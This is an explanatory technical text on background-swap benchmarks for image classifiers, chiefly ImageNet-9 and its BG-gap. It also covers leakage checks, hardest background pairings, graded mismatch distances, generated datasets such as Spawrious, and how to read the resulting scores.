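For the version called Only-BG-T, Xiao and colleagues removed the object and filled the hole with background from the same picture. They found the largest horizontal or vertical strip outside the bounding box, repeated it until it covered a whole picture, and copied the matching part into the hole. They avoided programs that learn to fill holes from other photographs, because such a program might learn that a gap in a picture of a flower usually contains an insect, and put one back. The three Mixed versions take their new backgrounds from these filled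 pictures.

| Version | Object | Background | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | ordinary accuracy |
| Only-BG-B | bounding box painted black | unchanged | how well the background predicts the class, with the size and proportions of the box still visible |
| Only-BG-T | bounding box filled with repeated background | unchanged | how well the background predicts the class with the object hidden |
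| No-FG | outline painted black | unchanged | how well the background and the object's silhouette together predict the class |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | recognition of the object without a scene |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class | accuracy after editing, when the background still suits the class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a randomly drawn class | accuracy when the background carries no information about the class |
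| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in a fixed order | accuracy when the background always points to the same wrong class |

For Mixed-Next, the class order is dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate, fish. Each class receives backgrounds from the next class in the list, so dogs get backgrounds from bird pictures, and fish, the last class, get theirs from dog pictures.

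Xiao and colleagues illustrate the versions with one photograph of an insect, classified by a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network labeled the original picture "insect", and did the same for Only-BG-T, which contains no insect. When a black rectangle or silhouette replaced the insect, the network predicted "bird", although the rest of the scenery was the same. Painting an object black therefore does more than remove it, because the black patch also affects the prediction.

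The network also answered "insect" for Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. It answered "instrument" for Mixed-Next, where the new background came from an instrument picture, and for Only-FG, where the insect stands on plain black. The cut-out itself may therefore look enough like an instrument to mislead the network whenever the background doesn't help. A tester who had only the Mixed-Next picture would miss this possibility and might conclude that the network followed the background.

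### Turning 1,000 answers into nine

A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, so a tester has to convert its output to ImageNet-9's nine broad classes before scoring it. One method takes the network's most probable class and looks up which broad class it belongs to. Another adds the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad class and picks the largest total. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), a study of how classifiers respond to edited pictures, uses the second method for 24 pretrained ImageNet classifiers.

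The two methods can disagree. Suppose a network gives "banjo" a probability of 0.20 and each of eight kinds of insect 0.07. The most probable single class is an instrument, but the insects add up to 0.56. Adding better suits a test in which the kind of insect does not matter. The sum must use probabilities, as in *DECAF*, because the raw scores that a network computes first have no meaningful sum.

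The methods also treat the other 630 ImageNet classes differently. If a network's top answer for an insect on a forest floor is "mushroom", the lookup method must count an error or discard the answer, whereas the adding method still picks whichever of the nine broad classes has the highest total probability. However, adding favors broad classes that contain more ImageNet classes. A network that gave every ImageNet class the same probability would assign 11.6% to dogs and 1.6% to fish, so it would always answer "dog". It would still be right one time in nine on a balanced test set, but the bias may produce too many "dog" answers on pictures that give the network little information.

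*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) applies the adding method to another set of pasted objects, with eight classes. A network that already has nine outputs needs no conversion. If a network produces only features, a tester can train a simple classifier on those features using the Original pictures and then test it on the edited ones, as *LeVLJEPA* (2026) does.

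### Why the comparison is with Mixed-Same

The BG-gap, the main score of the benchmark, compares two of the edited versions:

$$\text{BG-gap}=\text{accuracy on Mixed-Same}-\text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

A pasted object can have rough edges or keep a thin rim of its old background, and either could change a classifier's answer even if the new background suited the object perfectly. The difference between accuracy on the untouched pictures and Mixed-Rand accuracy would therefore include the effect of these defects. Both Mixed versions have them, so comparing those versions with each other removes most of the effect.

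Xiao and colleagues showed how much the choice of training data matters by testing two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on IN-9L.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 | 14.3 |

The networks look equally sensitive to the background when measured from Original, but their BG-gaps differ. The ImageNet network had already lost 13.9 points, most of its total fall, on Mixed-Same, where the background still came from the right class. For the IN-9L network, most of the fall came from changing the background's class.

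The same table also shows that a smaller BG-gap need not mean higher accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The two networks are almost equally accurate there, and the ImageNet network has the smaller gap because it does worse on matching backgrounds. This is consistent with less reliance on background, since a network that ignores the background gains nothing when it matches the object. But for someone who needs to classify objects in unexpected places, the two networks would work about equally well.

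Accuracy falls from Original to Mixed-Same partly because the new backgrounds remove useful clues, not only because editing damages the images. A flamingo in Mixed-Same may stand in a forest taken from a picture of a toucan. The forest suits the class but not the species, and a classifier that associates flamingos with shallow water loses a clue it had in the original photograph. The BG-gap does not count this loss, so it measures reliance on backgrounds only at the level of the nine broad classes.

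Mixed-Rand also contains some matching backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues describe its backgrounds as giving no information about the correct label, which requires that the draw include the object's own class. If they draw all nine classes equally often, one picture in nine has a background from the right class. Writing $A_{same}$ for accuracy on matching backgrounds and $A_{diff}$ for accuracy on backgrounds from the other eight classes,

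$$\text{BG-gap}=A_{same}-\left(\tfrac19A_{same}+\tfrac89A_{diff}\right)=\tfrac89\,(A_{same}-A_{diff}).$$

The difference in accuracy between matching and non-matching backgrounds is therefore an eighth larger than the BG-gap, or 6.75 points for the ImageNet network and about 16 for the IN-9L network. A classifier that identified every background correctly and ignored the object would have a BG-gap of 89 points, not 100.

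### What backgrounds alone could predict in 2020

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each kind of picture with the object removed. They tested each network on new pictures of the same kind and on ordinary photographs. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Trained on | Accuracy on new pictures of the same kind | Accuracy on Original |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-T | 50.3% | 49.1% |
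| Only-BG-B | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| No-FG | 70.9% | 48.9% |

The paper summarizes the results as around 40–50%, which is accurate for the last column. The 70.9% for No-FG is much higher because those pictures keep the object's outline, and a black shape with wings and a beak is recognizable as a bird without the trees behind it. Only-BG-B hides the outline, though the black box can still reveal the object's size. Only-BG-T therefore comes closest to measuring the background alone, and a network trained without objects still classified nearly half of those pictures correctly.

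Silhouettes became more useful with more training data. A network trained on the ordinary pictures of the smaller set scored 42.2% on No-FG and 32.9% on Only-BG-B, a difference of 9 points. For a network trained on IN-9L the scores were 55.8% and 34.0%, a difference of 22. (The paper's text describes the first difference as small and the second as about 13 points. Those descriptions fit a comparison with Only-BG-T, where the networks scored 40.5% and 43.6%, better than the comparison with Only-BG-B that the text names.)

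Backgrounds help predict the class, and classifiers learn to use them in ordinary training, but for these nine classes a classifier can be almost as accurate with the object alone. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on Only-FG scored 84.2%, while one trained and tested on the original photographs scored 86.0%. This comparison slightly favors the object, since a clean outline on black is easier to recognize than an animal partly hidden in undergrowth.

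The network trained on Only-FG images, which have no backgrounds, was not robust to backgrounds. Its accuracy fell to 54.6% on the original photographs.

### BG-gaps in 2020

Xiao and colleagues found BG-gaps from 6.0 points (ResNet-50) to 13.6 points (MobileNet-v3, a small network) among five networks trained on ImageNet. Five networks trained on IN-9L had larger gaps, from 12.6 points (a wider version of ResNet-50) to 22.0 points (AlexNet, a much older design).

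A network trained only on backgrounds, using Only-BG-T, provides a reference point for these gaps. It scored 45.8% on Mixed-Same and 17.1% on Mixed-Rand, a BG-gap of 28.7 points. This is far below the 89 points of a perfect background rule, because real backgrounds are imperfect clues. Compared with 28.7 points, AlexNet's gap of 22.0 is large. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L had half the gap of the background-only network and was far more accurate on both versions.

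On Only-BG-T, which shows backgrounds without objects, the networks trained on IN-9L scored between 41.5% and 45.7%, and those trained on ImageNet scored between 11.9% and 20.7%. The ImageNet networks also had smaller BG-gaps, but the Only-BG-T scores may exaggerate how much less they rely on backgrounds. An ImageNet network can choose from hundreds of other classes, and an empty lakeside may well resemble one of them more than any animal. If the tester takes only the top answer and counts such answers as errors, a network can score low on empty scenes and still use those scenes when an object is present.

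ResNet-50 also shows a larger difference between the two kinds of training than the wider ResNet-50, the only other design Xiao and colleagues tested with both. The wider network's BG-gap was 8.7 points after training on ImageNet and 12.6 after training on IN-9L, a difference of about 4 points, compared with 8 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Xiao and colleagues considered two explanations for why ImageNet networks had smaller gaps. The first was that finer labels might force a network to use the object, since different breeds of dog, for example, appear in similar places. To test this, they took 16 narrow classes from each of the nine groups and trained networks on the same pictures with finer and finer labels. The BG-gap fell from about 15.6 points with 9 labels to 13.3 with 144, which accounts for only part of the difference in ResNet-50.

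The other explanation is that ImageNet has more pictures. When Xiao and colleagues trained on random portions of the same data, the largest sixteen times the size of the smallest, accuracy rose with more data but the BG-gap hardly changed. Yet in their full table of results, a ResNet-50 trained on the 45,405 pictures of the smaller set had a BG-gap of 20.2 points, about six more than the one trained on IN-9L. The two sets differ in more than size, because IN-9L includes pictures with no bounding box or several. The variety of the added pictures may matter more than their number, but this comparison cannot separate the two. Xiao and colleagues leave the cause open.

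These figures describe networks available in 2020. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a BG-gap of 2.4 points for a model that finds the object and masks out the rest. In the same comparison, however, networks first trained with DINOv2, a newer method that learns from unlabeled pictures, had larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet.

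### What the swap holds fixed

Background-swap tests improve on splits of real photographs by pairing pictures that show the same object on different backgrounds. *DECAF*, for example, pairs each Mixed-Same picture with its Mixed-Rand counterpart, so only the background changes. If a classifier names the object correctly in only one picture of a pair, the difference between the backgrounds must have caused the change, alone or in combination with the object's edges. A NICO split has no such pairs, so a fall in accuracy in dim light or in water may come from the dog's altered appearance.

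Editing also lets a tester examine a finished classifier without retraining it. With a NICO split, the tester chooses which contexts each class has in training and then has to train a network on that choice. ImageNet-9 works with any model that can classify images into the nine classes. But the tester usually doesn't control what the model learned from. ImageNet and IN-9L contain dogs on grass, on beds and in snow in whatever proportions the photographs happened to have.

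ImageNet-9 classifies each background by the object that originally appeared in front of it, so a Mixed-Rand picture need not be unusual. A lawn from a bird picture counts as a bird background, though dogs on lawns are common in ImageNet. Other Mixed-Rand pictures are strange, such as a fish on a road. The BG-gap averages over both kinds, so it measures how much a classifier gains from backgrounds typical of the class, and is not a direct measure of how well it performs in rare settings. It also cannot show that a model fails on snow, as NICO's context labels could, because ImageNet-9 does not label its backgrounds by setting.

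The replacement backgrounds are also familiar, because they come from photographs of the nine classes. A network trained on those classes has probably learned to associate similar scenes with other objects, which makes Mixed-Rand resemble the adversarial split of NICO. A network may do badly on Mixed-Rand and still do well on unfamiliar scenes, which a tester can check with the shared contexts of NICO++.

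Pasting an object onto a new background disrupts the visual fit between the two. A real dog on snow casts a shadow, sinks in a little and is lit by the same sky as the ground, while a pasted dog keeps the lighting of its original photograph and may float above the horizon. Mixed-Same partly controls for this because its objects are pasted too, but a dog moved from one lawn to another probably fits better than a dog moved to a reef. Some of the BG-gap may therefore reflect poor visual fit, as well as the association between scenes and classes.

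Some benchmarks, like NICO, sort real photographs instead of editing them. Li mentions CounterAnimal, which compares photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds, and MetaShift, which groups pictures by their annotated contexts. A tester can learn more by using both edited and sorted photographs on the same model. If accuracy falls sharply on real photographs of unusual places but the BG-gap is small, misleading backgrounds are probably not the main cause, and the tester should check for changes in the object's pose, lighting, distance from the camera or other aspects of its appearance.

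## Choosing the new backgrounds and checking the edit

A tester who edits photographs must choose which background to put behind each object, and the score depends heavily on that choice. In an experiment by Li, a group of classifiers averaged 57.7% when eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background were combined in one way, and 43.7% when the same cut-outs and backgrounds were combined in another. Editing can also damage a picture, so the tester has to check that a fall in accuracy comes from the new background and not from the cutting and pasting.

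| Choice of background | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| from a randomly drawn class | average accuracy when the background carries no information about the object |
| from one fixed wrong class | average accuracy when the background always points to the same wrong answer |
| the worst one for each object | the share of objects for which at least one background causes an error |
| one hardest pairing of object and background labels | average accuracy under a difficult arrangement that is the same for every model |
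| graded by distance from the object's class | how accuracy changes as the mismatch grows |

### Random and fixed wrong classes

In ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand places each object on a background from a random class, while Mixed-Next always uses a background from the next class in the list. The ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on IN-9L scored 75.6% on Mixed-Rand and 71.2% on Mixed-Next. Nearly two points of this 4.4-point gap arise because about one Mixed-Rand background in nine comes from the object's own class. The rest may be due to the order of the classes, since Mixed-Next tests only nine of the 72 possible mismatched pairs of object and background classes.

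A fixed wrong background still identifies the object. If dogs always appear on bird backgrounds, a bird background indicates a dog. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Next pictures learned to use this pairing. It scored 78.1% on new Mixed-Next pictures but only 48.5% on Mixed-Same, where the background matches the object's class. On backgrounds with the object removed, it was right 8.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A fixed pairing is therefore a sound test only for models that have not trained on it.

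### The worst background for each object

Xiao and colleagues also looked for backgrounds that would make a network name the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5% of the foregrounds.

This does not mean that the network is wrong 87.5% of the time. Mixed-Rand accuracy is a share of pictures, each with one background. The 87.5% is a share of objects, and an object counts as soon as one background out of many succeeds. Suppose each background has a probability $p$ of misleading the network about a given object, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $N$ backgrounds succeeds is

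$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, trying 36 backgrounds gives 3.5%, and trying 3,600 gives 97%. (The ImageNet-9 test set has 3,600 pictures from the eight classes other than the object's own.) The network is the same in both cases, and its average accuracy barely drops. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the number of backgrounds tried, and it should not be compared with an average, including by subtracting one from the other.

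Real backgrounds are not independent, because some mislead a network about many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and trying every insect background raised that only to 66.55%. Searching separately for each image is a good way to find such backgrounds and the right test if an adversary can choose the scene, but it is poorly suited to comparing classifiers because each one is tested on different pictures.

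### One hardest pairing for every classifier

In a preprint of November 2026, Li looked for one difficult test to use for every classifier. A pairing puts each kind of object on a different kind of background, for example trucks on sea and cats on grass. Li asked whether the pairing that is hardest for some classifiers is also hard for other classifiers and on new photographs.

Li took the objects and backgrounds from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. There were 100 cut-outs each of cars, buses, dogs, trucks, cats, airplanes, horses and trains, and 100 patches each of sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds. At least 90% of every patch is a single material. Li pasted each cut-out once onto each kind of background, always in the centre and at the same size, which made 6,400 pictures. A pairing uses eight of the 64 combinations,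 or 800 pictures. Every pairing contains the same cut-outs and patches, so pairings differ only in which objects appear on which backgrounds.

Li tested 40 ImageNet classifiers with ordinary accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. After sorting them by accuracy, Li took them two at a time and flipped a coin to assign one to a selection half and the other to an evaluation half. Li used the selection half's scores to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings of objects with backgrounds, then tested the evaluation half on that pairing, with 200 random pairings as the baseline. Li counted only classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds, a check described below.

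On the photographs used to choose the pairing, the accuracy of the 18 qualifying classifiers in the evaluation half fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. But the worst of 40,320 candidate pairings is likely to look worse than it really is. When Li allowed for the search, the lower bound on the drop was 1.3 points, below the 3 points Li had set in advance as the smallest drop worth counting. The better evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs, on which the accuracy of the 14 qualifying classifiers fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. On a third set of photographs, the drop was 7.1 points.

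The drop is very uneven across the eight combinations.

| Combination in the hardest pairing | Drop from random pairings, new photographs (points) | Change from plain grey, first photographs (points) | Share of the object's COCO photographs that contain the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane on building | 22.9 | −51.3 | 37% |
| truck on sea | 13.9 | −21.4 | 2% |
| bus on concrete wall | 6.9 | −16.0 | 19% |
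| cat on grass | 6.4 | −23.9 | 5% |
| horse on snow | 2.6 | −10.7 | 3% |
| dog on sky | 1.3 | −0.4 | 18% |
| train on tree | 0.2 | −3.3 | 60% |
| car on clouds | −1.8 | −12.1 | 16% |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on sea account for 70% of the total. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the remaining pairing lowered the score by 3.0 points on the new photographs, with a lower bound of 0.6, too low to meet Li's criterion. So the result that carries over to other classifiers is mostly about airplanes and trucks.

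Hard combinations can also be common. More than a third of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building, presumably because airports have terminals, while horses on snow are rare and their score fell little. However, a terminal behind an airplane looks different from a wall of windows with an airplane pasted onto it, and the classifiers learned from ImageNet, not COCO. The scoring may also contribute, because adding up class probabilities favours objects with many ImageNet classes, and dogs have 118 while airplanes have one. But horses and trains also have one class each, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

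A tester may not need the full search. Li measured two pairings on all 20 evaluation classifiers. The hardest of the 200 random pairings, again judged by the selection half, lowered accuracy on the new photographs by 5.3 points, and the hardest pairing from the full search lowered it by 6.5, a difference within the uncertainty. In 79 pairs of classifiers, one was reliably ahead of the other on the new photographs, and by Li's criterion the hard pairing reversed none of these leads.

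### Grading the mismatch

The mismatch between an object and its new background can also vary in degree. The forest behind a wolf, for example, suits a fox better than it suits a television. In their November 2026 preprint *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure how accuracy changes with the degree of mismatch.

They took their measure of distance from classifiers. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier holds one list of weights for each of the 1,000 classes, and the class whose list best fits a picture's features gets the highest score. For classes $i$ and $j$ with lists $u_i$ and $u_j$, the distance is

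$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

The distance is zero if the two lists point in the same direction and one if they are perpendicular. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They gave each background the class of the object they had removed from it, and ranked all the other classes by their distance from that class.

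The data set has 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-outs from 918 classes. For the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models on 953,862 pictures, made by combining 260 of the backgrounds with objects at all distances. Every model became less accurate as the distance grew, losing between 9 and 19 points, and 14.5 on average, from the nearest 25 ranks to the farthest 25.

Some of that fall occurs because the cut-outs that appear at large distances happen to be harder to recognize, regardless of the mismatch. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out, 9.9 of the 14.5 points remained.

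The steady decline is also an average over 260 backgrounds. For 76 of them, accuracy tended to rise with distance. These were more often human-related scenes, such as rooms and roads, while the strongest declines came mostly from nature scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people expect fewer kinds of object in a forest than in a living room, but they did not test this.

A larger problem is that the word "semantic" in the paper's subtitle may not fit the results. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, the curve was U-shaped. When they used a language model's representations of the class names, it fell and then rose above its starting point. Only distances based on telling classes apart in pictures gave the steady decline. This decline does not depend on reusing the tested models' own weights, since models from unrelated families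 fell by 13.3 points, and distances built from three other networks gave a fall of 12.0. But classes that often share scenery may well have similar weights. If so, part of the result is that a background does less harm to objects that often appear in similar places, which is close to what the BG-gap already measures.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the inner workings of a vision transformer, a model that divides a picture into small patches and combines their information into one answer. Most of the extra errors at large distances occurred on pictures in which few patches pointed to the object. In a smaller group of errors, many patches pointed to the object and the final answer was still wrong, but the right class was nearly always among the top five. A rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the runner-up raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they chose the rule on the same pictures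 they used to measure the gain.

### Pasting the object back

Pasting each object back onto its own background is the most direct way to check an edit. The scene stays the same, so any change in a classifier's answers comes from the editing. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures was more than eight above or below its number on the originals. Of the 20 classifiers in the evaluation half, two failed this test on the first set of photographs and six on the new set. Keeping all 20 would have barely changed the result.

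A small net change can hide larger changes in both directions. Among the classifiers that passed on the new photographs, pasting the objects back turned between 3 and 11 right answers wrong and between 3 and 16 wrong answers right. These changes hardly matter for an average, but before attributing a particular error to a particular background, a tester should drop the objects for which pasting back changes the classifier's answer.

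The check can also miss flaws in the cut-out. A thin rim of grass left around a dog disappears when the dog is pasted back onto its original lawn, but stands out on snow. Passing the check therefore shows only that the blending itself does little harm.

ImageNet-9 would benefit from the same check, which would show how much of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's 13.9-point loss on Mixed-Same comes from editing.

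### Comparing with a plain background

Placing the cut-out on plain grey shows whether a classifier can recognize it at all. If accuracy is already low on grey, the new scene is not the main cause of the errors. Airplanes on buildings pass this test, because in Li's selection half, classifiers recognized the same airplanes far more often on grey than on buildings.

Grey and the average background are different baselines, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Cars on clouds scored 12.1 points below cars on grey, but slightly above cars on the average background. No background in Li's test clearly beat grey, and even airplanes on sky scored 5.5 points below airplanes on grey. In ImageNet-9, by contrast, the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 84.1% on black backgrounds, between its 89.9% on matching scenes and its 75.6% on random ones. The results probably differ because Li's patches show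 one material filling the frame, which adds texture but not much of a scene.

A plain background can mislead a classifier too. One network classified an insect on a black background as an instrument. Bersch and colleagues therefore tested black, white and random-noise backgrounds. In their main comparison, the choice among the three made little difference to accuracy, which was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs.

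### Cut edges and traces of the old scene

If a visible seam caused the errors, changing the seam should change the result. When Li blurred the edges of the cut-outs, the drop went from 6.5 to 6.2 points. In a separate test, trimming one pixel from the edges changed it from 6.6 to 6.8. Bersch and colleagues measured the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge in 30,000 pictures, and adjusting for it barely changed the decline with distance. Seams therefore explain little of either result, though neither study can rule out subtler mismatches, such as an object lit from the wrong side.

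Traces of the old scene are harder to deal with. Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same is meant to cancel their effect, but may not do so completely. A rim of water left around a fish is the only scenery in a Mixed-Rand image that suggests "fish", whereas the new background in Mixed-Same already suggests it, so the rim adds less there. Traces would then raise accuracy more on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same, and the BG-gap would understate how much a model relies on backgrounds.

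### Testing for leakage

A background-only picture can still reveal something about the missing object. In Only-BG-B, for example, the black box can show the object's size. To measure this leakage, Xiao and colleagues took networks that had no chance to learn which scenes go with which objects and tested them on background-only pictures. Without leakage, these networks should score about 11%, the rate of random guessing.

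A network trained only on foregrounds scored about 23%, and one trained on Mixed-Rand, where the backgrounds are random, scored about 15%. Xiao and colleagues attribute both results to the size of the box. They suggest that size is harder to learn from Mixed-Rand pictures because the object has a background behind it.

Box size may not be the only clue the foreground-trained network uses. It was almost as accurate on Only-BG-T (22.6%), where background from the same picture fills the box, as on Only-BG-B (23.6%), where the box is black. The seams of the filled area may still show its size. But the uncleaned training cut-outs may also contain pieces of the original background, from which a network could learn that fish go with water. It could also learn that insects are often green, and then classify a leaf as an insect. Covering every object with a box of the same size would help separate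 these explanations, because it would remove only the size clue.

Whatever its cause, this leakage means that a score on background-only pictures reflects more than the scenery. A network trained on Only-BG-T reached 50.3% on such pictures, probably with some help from leaked information about the missing object.

### Filling the hole

Xiao and colleagues filled holes with repeated strips because a learned inpainting program might put an insect back where one had been removed. A background-only picture would then contain the object it is supposed to lack, and a dog pasted onto the scene would share it with an insect. They add that such programs can be slow, and inaccurate when the hole is large, as it often is in ImageNet. Repeated strips avoid these problems but leave an unnatural pattern, which adds to the differences between an edited picture and a photograph.

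Bersch and colleagues used a learned program to fill in the removed areas, but a person supervised it. That person marked the area to remove, reran the program if necessary, and kept only backgrounds that looked right. They needed this supervision because automatic filling often left duplicated textures, implausible structures or remains of the object.

Inspecting the edited images can reveal a second insect, but not every clue to the removed object. On the finished backgrounds, six representative models still predicted the removed object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Most of this accuracy probably comes from genuine context, such as a reef that suggests a reef fish. A leftover shadow would also raise the score, as would foliage that the program drew because it had detected signs of an insect.

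### Generating the whole picture

Generating pictures from text descriptions avoids the need to cut out objects. For the Spawrious dataset, Lynch and colleagues wrote descriptions that combined a dog breed with a coat colour, a pose, a place and a time of day, and gave them to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. A captioning program then described each picture, and they kept the pictures whose captions contained key words such as "dog". Spawrious contains 152,064 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six kinds of place.

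In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual place in training. In the hardest of these tests, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another are in the jungle, and the rest are on the beach. All the test bulldogs are in the mountains, where most dachshunds were in training. In the many-to-many version, one pair of breeds shares two places in training and the other pair shares two different places. The pairs swap places in the test. Because the place only narrows the answer to two breeds in training, a model has to learn something about the dogs, but it can still fail when the places change.

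A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 98–99% on familiar combinations, 71.3% on the hard one-to-one test and 58.7% on the hard many-to-many test. Guessing would give 25%. The model's errors tended to depend on the background. In the hard one-to-one test, for example, it often labelled dachshunds on snow as labradors, the breed that was usually on snow in training.

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ordinary training did, but the order of difficulty did not hold for every network. In the many-to-many version, a ResNet-18 scored lower on the hard test than on the medium one (47.0% against 51.4%), while the larger ResNet-50 scored lower on the medium test (53.1% against 58.7%). Li's separate evaluation half guards against this dependence on the models used for selection.

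Generated pictures have no pasted edges, the lighting can suit both dog and scene, and the tester controls how often each breed appears in each place. But the tester loses the paired comparison, because changing "beach" to "snow" in the description produces a different dog. The generator was also trained on web photographs and may have picked up their correlations. If it draws dogs in snow with thicker fur, the object changes with the background, a problem that learned inpainting also has on a smaller scale.

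The labels may also be wrong, since a caption that mentions a dog does not confirm that the dog is a corgi. In the many-to-many version, breeds share places, so a model has to tell them apart by appearance, which makes the 98–99% accuracy on familiar combinations reassuring. But that accuracy does not show that the program draws corgis equally well in the test scenes. Training a comparison network on the test combinations, as Zhang and colleagues did for NICO++, would show whether those pictures are inherently harder to classify.

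### A checklist for an edited test

1. Choose backgrounds to suit the claim: random classes for an average, one fixed pairing to compare models on difficult scenes, graded distances for a trend, and a per-image search to find individual failures.
2. If the test uses deliberately hard backgrounds, select them with one group of models and one set of photographs, and report results on others.
3. Inspect the empty backgrounds for remains of the object, and test them for leakage with a model that has not learned from scenery.
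4. Score each object in its original photograph, pasted back onto its own background, and on at least two plain backgrounds.
5. Blur and trim the edges of the cut-outs, and run the test again.
6. Report accuracy for each combination of object and background, so that readers can see whether one or two of them produce most of the effect.

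## Reading the scores

A background-swap test gives two accuracies for each model, one on matching backgrounds and one on random ones. There are several reasonable ways to compare them. Suppose model A scores 95% on Mixed-Same and 85% on Mixed-Rand, while model B scores 70% and 60%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| BG-gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop (the gap divided by Mixed-Same accuracy) | 10.5% | 14.3% |
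| Error rate | from 5% to 15%, three times as high | from 30% to 40%, a third higher |
| Odds of a right answer | from 19 to 5.7, divided by 3.4 | from 2.3 to 1.5, divided by 1.6 |

The BG-gap is the same for both models. Model B looks more dependent on the background when we compare relative drops in accuracy, but model A does when we compare error rates or odds. Each model classifies 100 fewer of 1,000 pictures correctly when the backgrounds are changed. That difference equals two thirds of A's errors on random backgrounds and a quarter of B's.

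The choice of scale matters most when the models start from very different levels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, used two test sets whose accuracies were about twenty points apart. It compares gains in log-odds, because a model already near 100% has little room to gain. On that scale, A loses far more than B. But the plain gap is still the right measure if every mistake is equally bad, and A is still the better model to use because it is more accurate on both kinds of background.

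The gap is also a net figure, so larger changes in opposite directions can partly cancel out. Model A is wrong on only 5% of Mixed-Same pictures, so it can gain at most 5% and lose at most 15%. Model B could lose 40% and gain 30% and still have a gap of 10 points.

### Averages and worst groups

As with Waterbirds, when most images have matching backgrounds, the average hides a model's accuracy on the rest. If 95% of the backgrounds match, model A averages 94.5%.

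Even an average over Mixed-Rand alone can hide complete failures. Nine object classes and nine background classes make 81 combinations. If these are equally common, a model that gets every picture wrong in twelve combinations and every picture right in the rest scores 85%.

Worst-group accuracy would expose those failures, but it needs many pictures per group. With 4,050 pictures spread over 81 combinations, each combination has about 50. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in every combination, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 65% on average, by chance. A tester should therefore identify the worst combination on one set of pictures and measure its accuracy on another, as Li did with the hardest pairing.

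Low accuracy in the worst group can also have several causes. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) studies pictures with more than one shortcut, including the UrbanCars dataset, where both the scene and a second object are correlated with the type of car. The worst group there is usually the one in which both shortcuts are misleading, so its accuracy does not show which one caused the errors, or whether a training method that reduced reliance on one increased reliance on the other. The paper therefore reports separate drops in accuracy for an unusual scene (the "BG Gap"), an unusual second object, and both together. This BG Gap is a drop from ordinary accuracy, so it is not comparable with the BG-gap of ImageNet-9.

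### A larger gap with higher accuracy

A result from July 2026 shows how much scores depend on the measure and on how a model is tested. *LeVLJEPA* presents a way to train an image encoder, a kind of feature extractor, from pictures and their captions. The paper compares it with two established methods, InfoNCE and SigLIP, which pull matching pictures and captions together and push mismatched ones apart. The new method instead trains the network to predict the caption's representation from the picture's, and the reverse, without using mismatched pairs. All three encoders have the same design and learned from the same pool of about 92 million captioned pictures.

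For the ImageNet-9 test, the researchers froze each encoder and trained only a linear classifier, a single layer of weights, on the encoder's 768 output numbers for each Original training picture. The last three columns here are calculated by subtraction and division.

| Encoder | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | BG-gap | Growth in errors, Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand |
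|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 18.67 | 12.10 | 2.14 times |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 18.09 | 11.06 | 2.04 times |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 17.21 | 11.26 | 2.25 times |

LeVLJEPA has the highest accuracy in every version. The paper also concludes that LeVLJEPA is less sensitive to changes of background, because its accuracy drops least from Original. But SigLIP has the smallest BG-gap, the relative drop is 12.4% for both models, and errors grow most for LeVLJEPA. The results therefore support the claim of higher accuracy on random backgrounds for these pictures, but whether LeVLJEPA is less sensitive depends on the measure. The drop from Original is the weakest measure of sensitivity to background because it also includes any effect of editing the pictures.

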